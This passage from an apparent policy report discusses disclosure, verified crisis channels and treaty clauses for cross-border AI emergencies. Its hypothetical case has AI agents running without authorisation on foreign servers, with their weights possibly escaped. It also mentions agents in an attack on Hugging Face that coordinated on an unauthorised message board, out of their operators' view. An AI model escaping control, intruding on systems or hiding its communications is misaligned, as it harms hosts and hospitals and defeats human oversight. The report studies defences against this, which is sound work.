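The choice of whom to tell also caused trouble. Large cloud companies had months to prepare, while many smaller hosts learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress that it hadn't informed US cybersecurity officials before the flaws became public because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese company Lenovo. Secrecy also limited how many people could test the fixes. Three weeks after the disclosure, Intel asked customers to stop installing one update because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

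### Telling people part of it

Between full notice and silence, the developer in case B could give different people different amounts of information:

- Before the repair starts, enrolled hospitals learn which server it will change, when, and how to stop it.
- At the same time, foreign cybersecurity agencies learn the name of the software and how to recognise the attacks.
- The public learns that an emergency repair is under way in hospitals, and gets the details once most owners have installed the patch.

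Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. An early message to ten thousand hospitals should therefore contain nothing that an attacker could use to cause a disaster.

Since 2025 Project Zero has been testing telling the public about flaws a little sooner. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to the maker, it publishes the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Users learn that a repair should be coming, although attackers get a hint about where to look.

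The developer can also give the full evidence to a *neutral holder*, such as an AI institute in a country with no stake in the action. The holder could confirm that the evidence meets the agreed standard without showing it to the other parties. This is much better than asking them to trust the developer, but the holder may miss something that a hospital's own engineers would notice. Its records of unrepaired flaws would also be a target for theft.

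An agreement that allows delayed publication should set a date for it. In a 1968 memo on the port calls, a Japanese official recommended keeping the existing position until the international situation or public attitudes changed greatly. Officials used the memo to brief prime ministers and foreign ministers for about twenty years. An agreement for AI could require publication after 30 days unless an independent reviewer grants a short extension. The actor shouldn't decide on the extension alone, because it may also want to hide a mistake.

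### A sealed notice

The developer could also use a *cryptographic commitment* to prove later what it had written in a secret notice. This relies on a *hash function*, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a *hash*, written as 64 characters with the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

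Let m be the notice, r a long random number and H the hash function. The developer immediately publishes

c = H(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means that r and m are joined end to end. Later it publishes r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

The random number r prevents an attacker from guessing what the notice says. Suppose the notice named only one of 1,000 software products and one of 10,000 hospitals. Without r, an attacker could hash all 10 million combinations on an ordinary computer and find the match.

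In case B, the developer might write its notice at 9 p.m. on Friday, naming the flaw, the servers, the evidence and the risk that some machines will restart. It publishes the hash at 9:05 and starts the repairs at 10. On Tuesday it publishes the notice and the random number. If a hospital suspects that the developer added the warning about restarts after the hospital's server crashed, it can use the hash to check that the warning was written by 9:05 on Friday, provided the developer posted the hash somewhere it couldn't alter, such as a public log that several countries copy.

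But on Friday night the hospital's staff could see only 64 meaningless characters, so they had no reason to move the intensive care ward to a backup system. The hash also can't prove that the notice was true. A dishonest developer could prepare several notices, publish a hash of each and later reveal only the most flattering one. The agreement should therefore require the developer to number the hashes and publish the full text of every notice by a fixed date.

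Anthropic used commitments in a related way when it announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. It published hashes of its reports on unrepaired flaws and promised to release the details after the repairs. The company could then show later that it had found the flaws by April, without telling attackers how to use them in the meantime. The software's makers still needed private reports, because a hash doesn't reveal what the flaw is.

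### Consenting to terms that nobody may read

Even careful secrecy is open to the democratic objection that people can't consent to terms they aren't allowed to know, or vote out a government for a promise it hides. In 1795 Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle couldn't survive being made public. The Korea Minute fits this description well. Kishi's government knew what it was accepting but told parliament the opposite while parliament was considering the treaty.

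A defender of the Minute could answer that voters let governments make many decisions in private, and that publishing this one might have wrecked a treaty Japan needed. But if publication would have wrecked the treaty, the secrecy worked by keeping people from refusing, which strengthens the objection. International practice also favours publishing the terms. The UN Charter requires states to register their treaties, as Kitaoka and colleagues point out. Kitaoka and colleagues accept that publishing some details or negotiating records can do harm, but want governments to reconsider such secrecy as time passes, circumstances change or a new party takes office.

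The rules can be public while a particular use of them stays briefly secret. Police searches already work this way in many countries. The law sets out publicly when a judge may authorise a search, but the police don't warn the suspect before they arrive. Sato's 1969 statement suggests that this can also work between states. He told the Japanese public how their government would respond to an attack on South Korea without revealing any military plan. The statement wasn't a complete substitute for advance consent, since it promised only a quick decision.

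Public rules that are too vague don't help a hospital's patients, so the parties should publish who may act, on which kinds of system, for how long and with what review afterwards. They could keep an exact threshold confidential if they publish its permitted range and let an independent reviewer see the number. Everyone who gives consent should also know the number.

In case B, the hospitals could publish the agreement and a count of its uses but not the list of members, because a complete list would show attackers which hospitals had not enrolled. Patients at each hospital could still ask whether it had enrolled.

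## Trusted channels

Late on Friday, the developer in case A phones a foreign cloud host and reads out a list of servers to disconnect. The host has agreed in advance to act on such a notice, but its night staff have never heard the caller's voice. Acting on the call could take a bank offline if she is an impostor, but insisting on a letter from her head office would leave the agents running all weekend if she is genuine.

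### What a channel has to provide

A trusted channel lets its users verify who is speaking and that nobody has altered the message. An emergency channel also has to work during an attack and reach someone who can act.

| Requirement | What could happen in case A without it |
|---|---|
| Proof of who sent the message | Someone posing as the developer has a competitor's servers disconnected |
| Proof that nobody altered it | One changed digit in an address cuts off a clinic |
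| Availability under attack | The agents jam the line, or it runs over the network that the host is shutting down |
| A staffed desk | The notice sits in an inbox until Monday |
| Agreed message forms | The host takes "isolate" to mean "wipe" and destroys the evidence |
| Authority to pass the message on | The clerk who answers isn't allowed to wake the engineer |

Even a genuine, timely notice can fail if nobody passes it to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice didn't reach the crew of a Russian early-warning radar, who saw what looked like a missile fired from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode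 was.

All six requirements concern the channel. A message can come from the right person and arrive intact but still be false, because the sender is lying or has misread the logs. Engineers can test a channel in advance, but trust in the sender depends on the sender's record, what the sender would gain by lying, and how much of the message the receiver can check. For example, a host can compare the developer's list with its own rental records without trusting the sender.

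### What Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the *hotline*. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a written text and time to translate it. Over the next 25 years they added specific duties to notify each other:

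| Agreement | What each side must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline memorandum | Keep the link working and deliver incoming messages to its head of government | Continuously; promptly on receipt |
| 1971 accident measures agreement | Report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately |
| 1971 accident measures agreement | Report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk | Immediately |
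| 1971 accident measures agreement | Report planned missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction | In advance |
| 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Run a centre in its capital that exchanges launch notices and certain notices about dangerous activities at sea | As the underlying agreements require |
| 1988 launch notification agreement | Give the date, launch area and impact area of every strategic ballistic missile launch from land or submarine | At least 24 hours ahead |

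The 1963 memorandum didn't oblige either leader to send anything, but operators tested the link every hour. They also had a radio circuit in reserve, a sensible precaution because accidents in Denmark and Finland cut the cable. The leaders first used the link in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were heading towards the ship to investigate. He wanted to prevent the Soviet leaders from misreading the flight, and wasn't asking for their agreement.

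The 1971 agreement is the closest model for an AI incident because it requires notice of events that the weapon's owner may not yet understand, including possible or unexplained detonations. The owner must immediately try to make the weapon harmless, but the other side gets no right to do so. An AI version could require each government to report unexplained activity by its developers' agents on the other's networks whenever the other might mistake it for an attack. In Case A, a report would be due on Friday night, long before the engineers knew whether the weights were abroad.

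The risk reduction centres handle routine notices, such as those for test launches, which would have caused alarm if sent through the leaders' hotline. The centres work at a lower level, with permanent staff and standard forms. The 1988 agreement made the work even more routine by covering launches that went nowhere near the other country. A notice stays valid for four days, so a delay for bad weather doesn't need another message.

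Some of this exchange continued after relations worsened. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, a later arms control treaty, when Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. Russia nevertheless said it would keep giving notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the United States used them to send Russia a message about Russian interference in the American presidential election. The Russian government received the message but did not admit to interfering.

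### Lines that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. The main difficulty has been getting someone to answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that on the few occasions Washington had tried the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. When US forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon immediately requested a call between defence ministers, but China declined.

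Sometimes the refusal is policy. China broke off several military exchanges in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that a hotline was among them. It adds that the two countries agreed to restore the line in November 2023 but have used it little since. (The measures that China published in 2022 cancelled three sets of military talks and didn't mention a hotline, so the equipment may have stayed connected while officials refused to use it.)

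One of the cancelled exchanges was a series of meetings under a 1998 agreement on preventing accidents at sea and in the air. They resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, and have taken place twice a year since. The two navies met in Shanghai in November 2026, in the same week as a presidential summit. Defence officials had met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) counts this as their fourth such meeting, although some reports called it the first.

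The two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but they had not finished it by early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the US administration.

Chinese strategists have a reason to be wary of crisis links, because American forces may take more risks near China if they can always phone to explain themselves. Warning channels for AI could also encourage risk-taking if a developer's government came to treat a quick warning as an excuse for each escape. An agreement could reduce that danger by making the developer pay for the damage even when it gives notice promptly.

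### The AI incident channel of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI. China's statement the next day used the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications.

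The channel came out of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trade officials could reach an agreement quickly because they were already meeting, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt the channel. Finance ministries also don't normally have staff on duty overnight to handle computer intrusions.

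The public texts leave out most of what an operator would need:

- **What counts as an incident.** Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash.
- **What a notice must contain.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what notifications each side would give the other.
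- **Who answers, and what happens next.** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.
- **How fast.** Neither government has published a reply time.

Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. In case A, Triolo's definition would require a warning as soon as the engineers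 find the foreign servers, while Chan's might require them to wait for damage. Triolo's definition would also cover the repair system in case B if it entered a Chinese server uninvited, so Washington would have to report its own repair effort as an incident.

On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel through which the two countries would alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly. Bessent also expected the countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences.

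Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Trump told NBC the two had agreed guardrails were good. Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

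The summit doesn't seem to have settled how the channel would work. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" an incident-notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. That is a weaker commitment than the one in the September announcement, which presented the channel as agreed.

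The separate dialogue between officials was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (2026). Three days earlier, the law professor Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026) that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government had announced a result by early December, and it is unclear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

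Even a fully working channel would only carry messages. Neither September statement allows one country to disconnect, enter or repair a computer in the other, or requires either to act on a warning. If the agents in case A were on Chinese servers, Washington could use the channel to give notice and ask for help, and Beijing could refuse or not reply. The White House seems to want the channel limited in this way. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, said at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

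### When the caller may be a machine

A familiar voice is no longer reasonable evidence of who is calling, because AI can imitate it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers through a messaging app. A similar impostor could tell a cloud host to disconnect a hospital, or tell a government that an attack on its power grid was a harmless test.

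A *digital signature* is much harder to fake than a voice. The sender's device holds a secret number, the *private key*, and the receiver has a matching *public key*, which need not be secret. To sign a message, the device computes a signature from the message and the private key. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature against the message. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message or produced the signature without the private key.

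Signatures have weaknesses that matter in case A. An attacker can record a genuine order to disconnect a server and send it again a month later, when the server is back in normal use. Every signed message should therefore include a serial number and an expiry time. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, and agents that have broken into the developer's systems might use it too. The key should therefore be kept in a device that is off the company network and signs only when a person presses a button. The parties should exchange public keys in person, because an impostor who supplies a false key at the start will pass every later check.

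*Call-back* is a simpler method, in which the host's night staff hang up and dial the number printed in the agreement, never one that the caller offers. This stops an impostor who can imitate a voice well, but not one who can redirect calls inside the phone network. The parties can also use code words from a paper list that they exchanged by hand. They use each word only once, because an agent listening to the call could reuse it. One word could mean that the speaker is acting under threat.

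Each check takes time, so the parties should require more checks for more disruptive actions. A signature alone might be enough to freeze one suspect account, while disconnecting three hundred servers might also require the host to call back. The host can do both checks within a few minutes. The parties shouldn't let an AI system translate or summarise warnings unless a person also reads the original, because that system may share the fault the warning is about.

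An attacker may also monitor or block the channel. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised, so their operators could not safely assume they would stay out of ordinary chat channels. Even without an attacker, a network failure can disable the tools needed to repair it. In October 2021, a faulty configuration change took Facebook offline for about six hours and broke many of the internal tools its engineers needed to fix the problem.

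A backup link should use separate equipment. If three links are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three will be down together for about 30 seconds a year. But if all three run through one data centre and the agents get into it, the second and third links add no protection.

*Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses the AI channel. The institute, the American think tank whose warning levels for loss of control appeared earlier, has been developing a backup for governments called CATALINK, which it describes as a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or keeping them from escalating. CATALINK combines a messaging device with a network of relays that can keep working without the internet. The device has few functions, which gives an attacker less to exploit, and the institute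 wants its design to be open so that rival governments can inspect it for hidden ones.

No nuclear-armed state is known to depend on CATALINK, and ten thousand hospitals couldn't each have such a device. In case B, national cybersecurity agencies could receive the warning over a protected link and pass it to hospitals in a signed message, with a phone number to call back.

### Companies with the facts, governments with the line

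The government that owns a nuclear weapon also runs the hotline for reporting an accident. The companies involved in an AI incident may have no access to a government channel, even though the developer has the logs and the cloud host controls the server. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff.

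Suppose that in case A the warning goes from an engineer to the company's duty officer, then to the home government, the foreign government, a foreign regulator and finally the host. If each of these five handovers takes fifteen minutes, the host gets the warning after an hour and a quarter. If each has a 95% chance of going through promptly, all five will do so only 77% of the time. Technical details may also get lost on the way, because the officials in the middle can't tell which ones matter.

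Using two channels at once would be faster. The developer sends the server addresses directly to the host, which disconnects the servers under its standing consent. Meanwhile, the developer's government tells the foreign government that the agents came from a company and that no attack is under way. The host can disconnect the servers before the governments finish talking, and the governments don't need the full list of addresses for that conversation.

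Both governments would still want some control. The foreign government may not want an American company giving its hosts instructions, so it could insist on a copy of every message and keep the right to approve which hosts join. The developer's government may fear that engineers will reveal too much about a model to a rival, and Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An agreed form helps here as well, because it can have fields for the server address, the time and the requested action, and none for how the model works.

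A bilateral channel also leaves out everyone else. The agents in case A were in three countries, and a channel between Washington and Beijing might not reach any of them. A channel also doesn't help until someone decides to use it. The United States and Australia are close allies with plenty of ways to talk, but Australia didn't hear about the Medicare incident until long afterwards.

### Would a rival believe the warning?

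The main objection to a channel between rivals is that the receiver may take any warning for a trick. If Washington reports that escaped AI agents are inside a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing may suspect that the warning is a cover story for an American cyberattack, or that it is meant to make Chinese engineers shut down the system that is protecting them.

The usual reply is to develop "a habit of talking", which Kelly and colleagues call for in their title. Routine messages about small matters let each side learn whether the other tells the truth. Suppose Beijing starts out thinking it equally likely that Washington is always truthful or that 20% of its messages are false. After ten messages that all prove true, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is always truthful should rise to 1 / (1 + 0.8¹⁰), or about 90%. After twenty, it should be about 99%.

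This calculation assumes that a dishonest sender lies at random. A clever one would tell the truth about every small matter and lie only in the emergency, so twenty true messages would leave Beijing's estimate at 50%. The objection therefore holds for the most dangerous kind of liar, no matter how many friendly test messages Beijing receives.

Routine use is still worthwhile because it shows that the desk is staffed and that messages reach the people who need them, which would have helped in Moscow in 1995. It also shows the receiver what normal messages look like, so an odd one stands out. Drills should include a call at three in the morning on a public holiday and an occasional forged message that staff should reject.

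If a warning names server addresses, Chinese engineers can check it themselves instead of relying on the sender's honesty. They can first copy the disks and restrict traffic from the suspect machines, which does little harm if the warning is false, and postpone more drastic steps until they have their own evidence. A government that admits its own company's failure is also somewhat easier to believe than one that accuses somebody else, because the admission is embarrassing and may be expensive.

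Regular contact has to continue even when relations are bad, and the regular US-China meetings on accidents at sea stopped in August 2022 when relations worsened. The parties could make the AI channel a little harder to drop by requiring thirty days' notice before either suspends it, and by having technical staff rather than ministers run it day to day. Neither measure would stop a determined government, but ministers are less likely to notice a daily test message between technicians than a visiting delegation.

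Those technicians could send notices modeled on the 1988 agreement. A developer planning a large test of its agents' hacking abilities could give 24 hours' notice of the time, the internet addresses the test will use and a number to call if its traffic turns up elsewhere. Rivals would learn that a test was happening, but not what the model could do. If OpenAI had sent such a notice to other companies before its July test, Hugging Face would have had someone to phone on the first day of the attack, even if the agents had arrived from an unlisted address.

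## Agreements between states

With a phone number, Hugging Face would have known whom to call in July, but no one would have been obliged to act. When the machines are in another country, governments can agree beforehand who is allowed to act and who is required to. Researchers have published several proposals for such agreements, but no government appears to have adopted one.

### Five proposals

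The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that expects AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. It contains a full treaty text under which states led by the United States and China would halt the development of such AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) outlines a "conditional" treaty that would pause a model only if public safety institutes found it too dangerous.

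Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the ready-made treaty modules mentioned at the start. Somani, Friedman and colleagues advise governments and developers on behalf of RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). In a short statement in September 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, asked governments for agreements and institutions for AI "emergency preparedness". According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the signatories included the Chinese academics Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan.

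| Proposal | Trigger | Who may act | Permitted act | Notice owed | Means of objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | Credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to | Any party | Sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | Public statement at the start, or once security permits | Complaint to a council, which also reviews each action |
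| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes find a model's risk unacceptable | Each government, at home | Pausing the model's development | Not specified | Not specified |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | An agreed red line, or a trigger in national law | Governments and international bodies | Starting agreed protocols; temporary restrictions at home | Left to each module | Courts, for national powers |
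| Somani and colleagues | Still to be defined | Developers and governments | Containment, under plans still to be written | Perhaps mandatory incident reports | Not in the main recommendations |
| IDAIS statement | Tripwires still to be agreed | National safety authorities | Agreed contingency plans | Incident reports | Not specified |

### A treaty that permits force

Only MIRI's draft would let one state act inside another without fresh consent. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (*FLOP*), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. If a developer exceeds the draft's training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A state with credible evidence of such a run therefore doesn't have to show what the developer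 intended. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit to train, so the ban would cover work that companies already do.

A party should normally try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before it uses force, but it may skip these in an emergency. It may then sabotage the project over the internet, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, if the action is necessary and proportionate. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. Each state that signs would in effect give standing consent to such attacks on its own data centres.

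The draft doesn't require anyone to certify the evidence before an attack, so the attacking state judges it alone, and it doesn't have to warn the target. An Executive Council reviews the action and decides by consensus, but its first two members would be the United States and China. The voting rules don't require a member to step aside when the council reviews that member's attack, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself.

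Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council has fifteen members and decides most matters by majority, which makes it much harder for an attacker to block the review. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because it can respond and adapt faster.

Some of the draft's other powers are closer to the standing consent that an AI emergency needs:

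- If the council calls for a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site, the country concerned must grant access within 24 hours. It accepts up to 20 such inspections a year in advance, though it can refuse particular inspectors.
- The head of the treaty's technical body can immediately tighten the limit on training if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.
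- As a possible addition, the United States and China could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version of the treaty also uses deemed consent. A medium-sized training run may go ahead if the treaty's agency hasn't answered within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period any number of times.

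None of this would help much in case A. The draft mainly controls training and chips, while the agents come from a finished model that may be legal. If the developer's government used the draft's dispute procedure on Friday night, the foreign government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days, until Wednesday, to explain what it knew.

### Proposals that leave the action at home

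The conditional treaty is far less intrusive, because each government would pause only the models under its own control. Scholefield and colleagues propose that safety institutes test every model above a certain size during development. An institute may be able to examine in depth only models from its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. The proposal doesn't require a government to tell other governments about a pause, or give the developer a way to contest one. Developers would often have grounds to contest a pause because, as a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues points out, a model can pass a test of dangerous abilities without being dangerous in practice.

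Wilkinson and colleagues propose agreeing on the main obligations and wording of their modules before a crisis, and leaving states to decide on enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty when they adopt them. This makes drafting easier but postpones questions that states must settle to give standing consent. The proposal is more definite about national emergency powers, under which a government could demand data and temporarily restrict a system as soon as an agreed trigger occurred, under court supervision. Wilkinson and colleagues also want allied countries to form rapid-response teams of technical experts with an operational role, but they don't specify whether a team would need a new invitation each time.

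Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They ask governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and ask developers to write and practise escalation procedures. The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested in 2026 are a first step towards such a threshold. The IDAIS statement is even vaguer, but it shows that senior Chinese and Western scientists could agree on the need for tripwires and contingency plans.

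### What the nuclear and health treaties require

Two treaties in force deal with emergencies that cross borders. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

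The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state must "forthwith" tell the countries that might be affected what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must also answer their requests for more information. The convention doesn't give those countries a right to enter the plant or shut down the reactor. A separate convention covers foreign assistance, but the state that needs help has to ask for it and normally directs the helpers on its own territory.

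The duty to notify hasn't always led states to give notice. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and sent no notification. Russia could also have argued that the duty never arose, because the levels in most of Europe were too low to endanger health and the convention sets no numerical threshold for notification.

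The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, set precise deadlines. A state has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent health event. If the event may be an international emergency, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also ask the state to verify reports from other sources, and the state must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the state won't cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

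*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. For disease, the WHO's director-general decides after hearing a committee of experts and the affected state, which can't veto the decision. But the director-general can issue only recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. The WHO can't close a market, quarantine a city or send in a team uninvited.

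Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority that coordinates its work under the regulations. National governments keep the power to act. The amendments bind states that didn't reject them in time, which is a kind of deemed consent. The United States rejected them in July 2025, partly because it said they threatened its sovereignty.

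Precise deadlines haven't guaranteed prompt replies. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public announcement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. On 1 January they asked China for information, and they received it on 3 January, about a day late. Prompt notice can also hurt the country that gives it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Its government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. A country that expects such treatment has a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting.

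The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* makes a similar point about existing AI incident laws: "reporting is not response". The nuclear and health treaties leave the response to the state where the emergency occurs. An AI agreement could do the same and still save time if that state had decided in advance what people on its territory may do when a notice arrives.

### A clause for case A

Suppose a group of states adopted the following article:

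1. A developer's duty officer may send an emergency notice when the developer's logs show its agents running without authorisation on ten or more servers abroad.
2. The officer signs the notice and sends it at the same time to each cloud host concerned and to the contact point of each government. It gives the server addresses, the time of discovery and the action requested.
3. Each state permits hosts on its territory to disconnect any listed server that their own records link to the agents, without asking the state first. The host keeps a copy of the disks.
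4. Within thirty minutes, the host reports that it has acted or explains why it hasn't. If it doesn't reply, its government decides.
5. The host's government may forbid or reverse a disconnection at any time. The permission ends after 48 hours unless that government renews it.
6. Only the host, the server's owner or the government of the territory may carry out these acts. Nothing in this article lets a party enter, alter or attack a computer in another state.
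7. A common fund pays for honest mistakes, and the developer pays if it hid evidence or ignored the procedure. Reviewers from a state with no affected servers report within thirty days.

In case A, the duty officer confirms at 10:30 p.m. on Friday that the agents are on 120 foreign servers: 60 in country X, 40 in country Y and 20 in country Z. Only X and Y are parties to the agreement. She revokes the customer's credentials, blocks the foreign harnesses from using the model and sends the notices at 10:40.

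The host in X checks the signature, calls her back and compares the list with its rental records. Of the 60 addresses, 57 belong to the suspect customer, and the host disconnects them by 10:55. The other three belong to a company whose network the agents broke into. The host has no permission to disconnect those, so X's contact point phones the company, which unplugs the machines at two of the addresses and asks for more evidence about the third.

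Nobody at the host in Y answers. At 11:10 the decision passes to Y's government, whose duty official orders the disconnection and reaches a manager who carries it out at 11:50. This works only if Y has a law that allows such an order. Without one, Y can't keep its promise, so each state should have to show that it has this legal power before it joins the agreement.

In Z, the developer can only ask the host to suspend the account. The host may be willing to do so under its own terms of use, but it might not read the message until Monday. Meanwhile, network operators in X and Y can block traffic from the 20 servers in Z, because they would be acting on their own equipment.

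At 1 a.m. a clinic in X reports that its appointment system is down, because it was running on one of the disconnected servers. X's government gets the server reconnected, with most of its outside traffic blocked. The objection comes after the disconnection but early enough to limit the harm.

In this example, 99 of the 120 servers go offline within 70 minutes of the notice. If only the harnesses were abroad, the shutdown mainly prevents leftover damage. If the weights got out too, the remaining 21 servers might be enough for the agents to keep running. The clause leaves the developer and both governments much better off, but it doesn't guarantee containment.

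### Who decides what runs on national soil

Many governments would object that decisions about machines on their territory belong to officials who answer to their own voters. On this view, a foreign engineer shouldn't be able to have a server in a country switched off before anyone in that country's government has read her notice, however good her evidence is.

The model clause addresses much of this. The engineer can only ask a local company to act, and X's government can overrule both. X also keeps more control than a flag state that gives a foreign navy general authorisation to board its ships, because no foreign official acts on X's territory. A host that depends on American customers or chips may still feel unable to refuse an American developer's request. X could address that by limiting the permission to hosts and server types it has approved.

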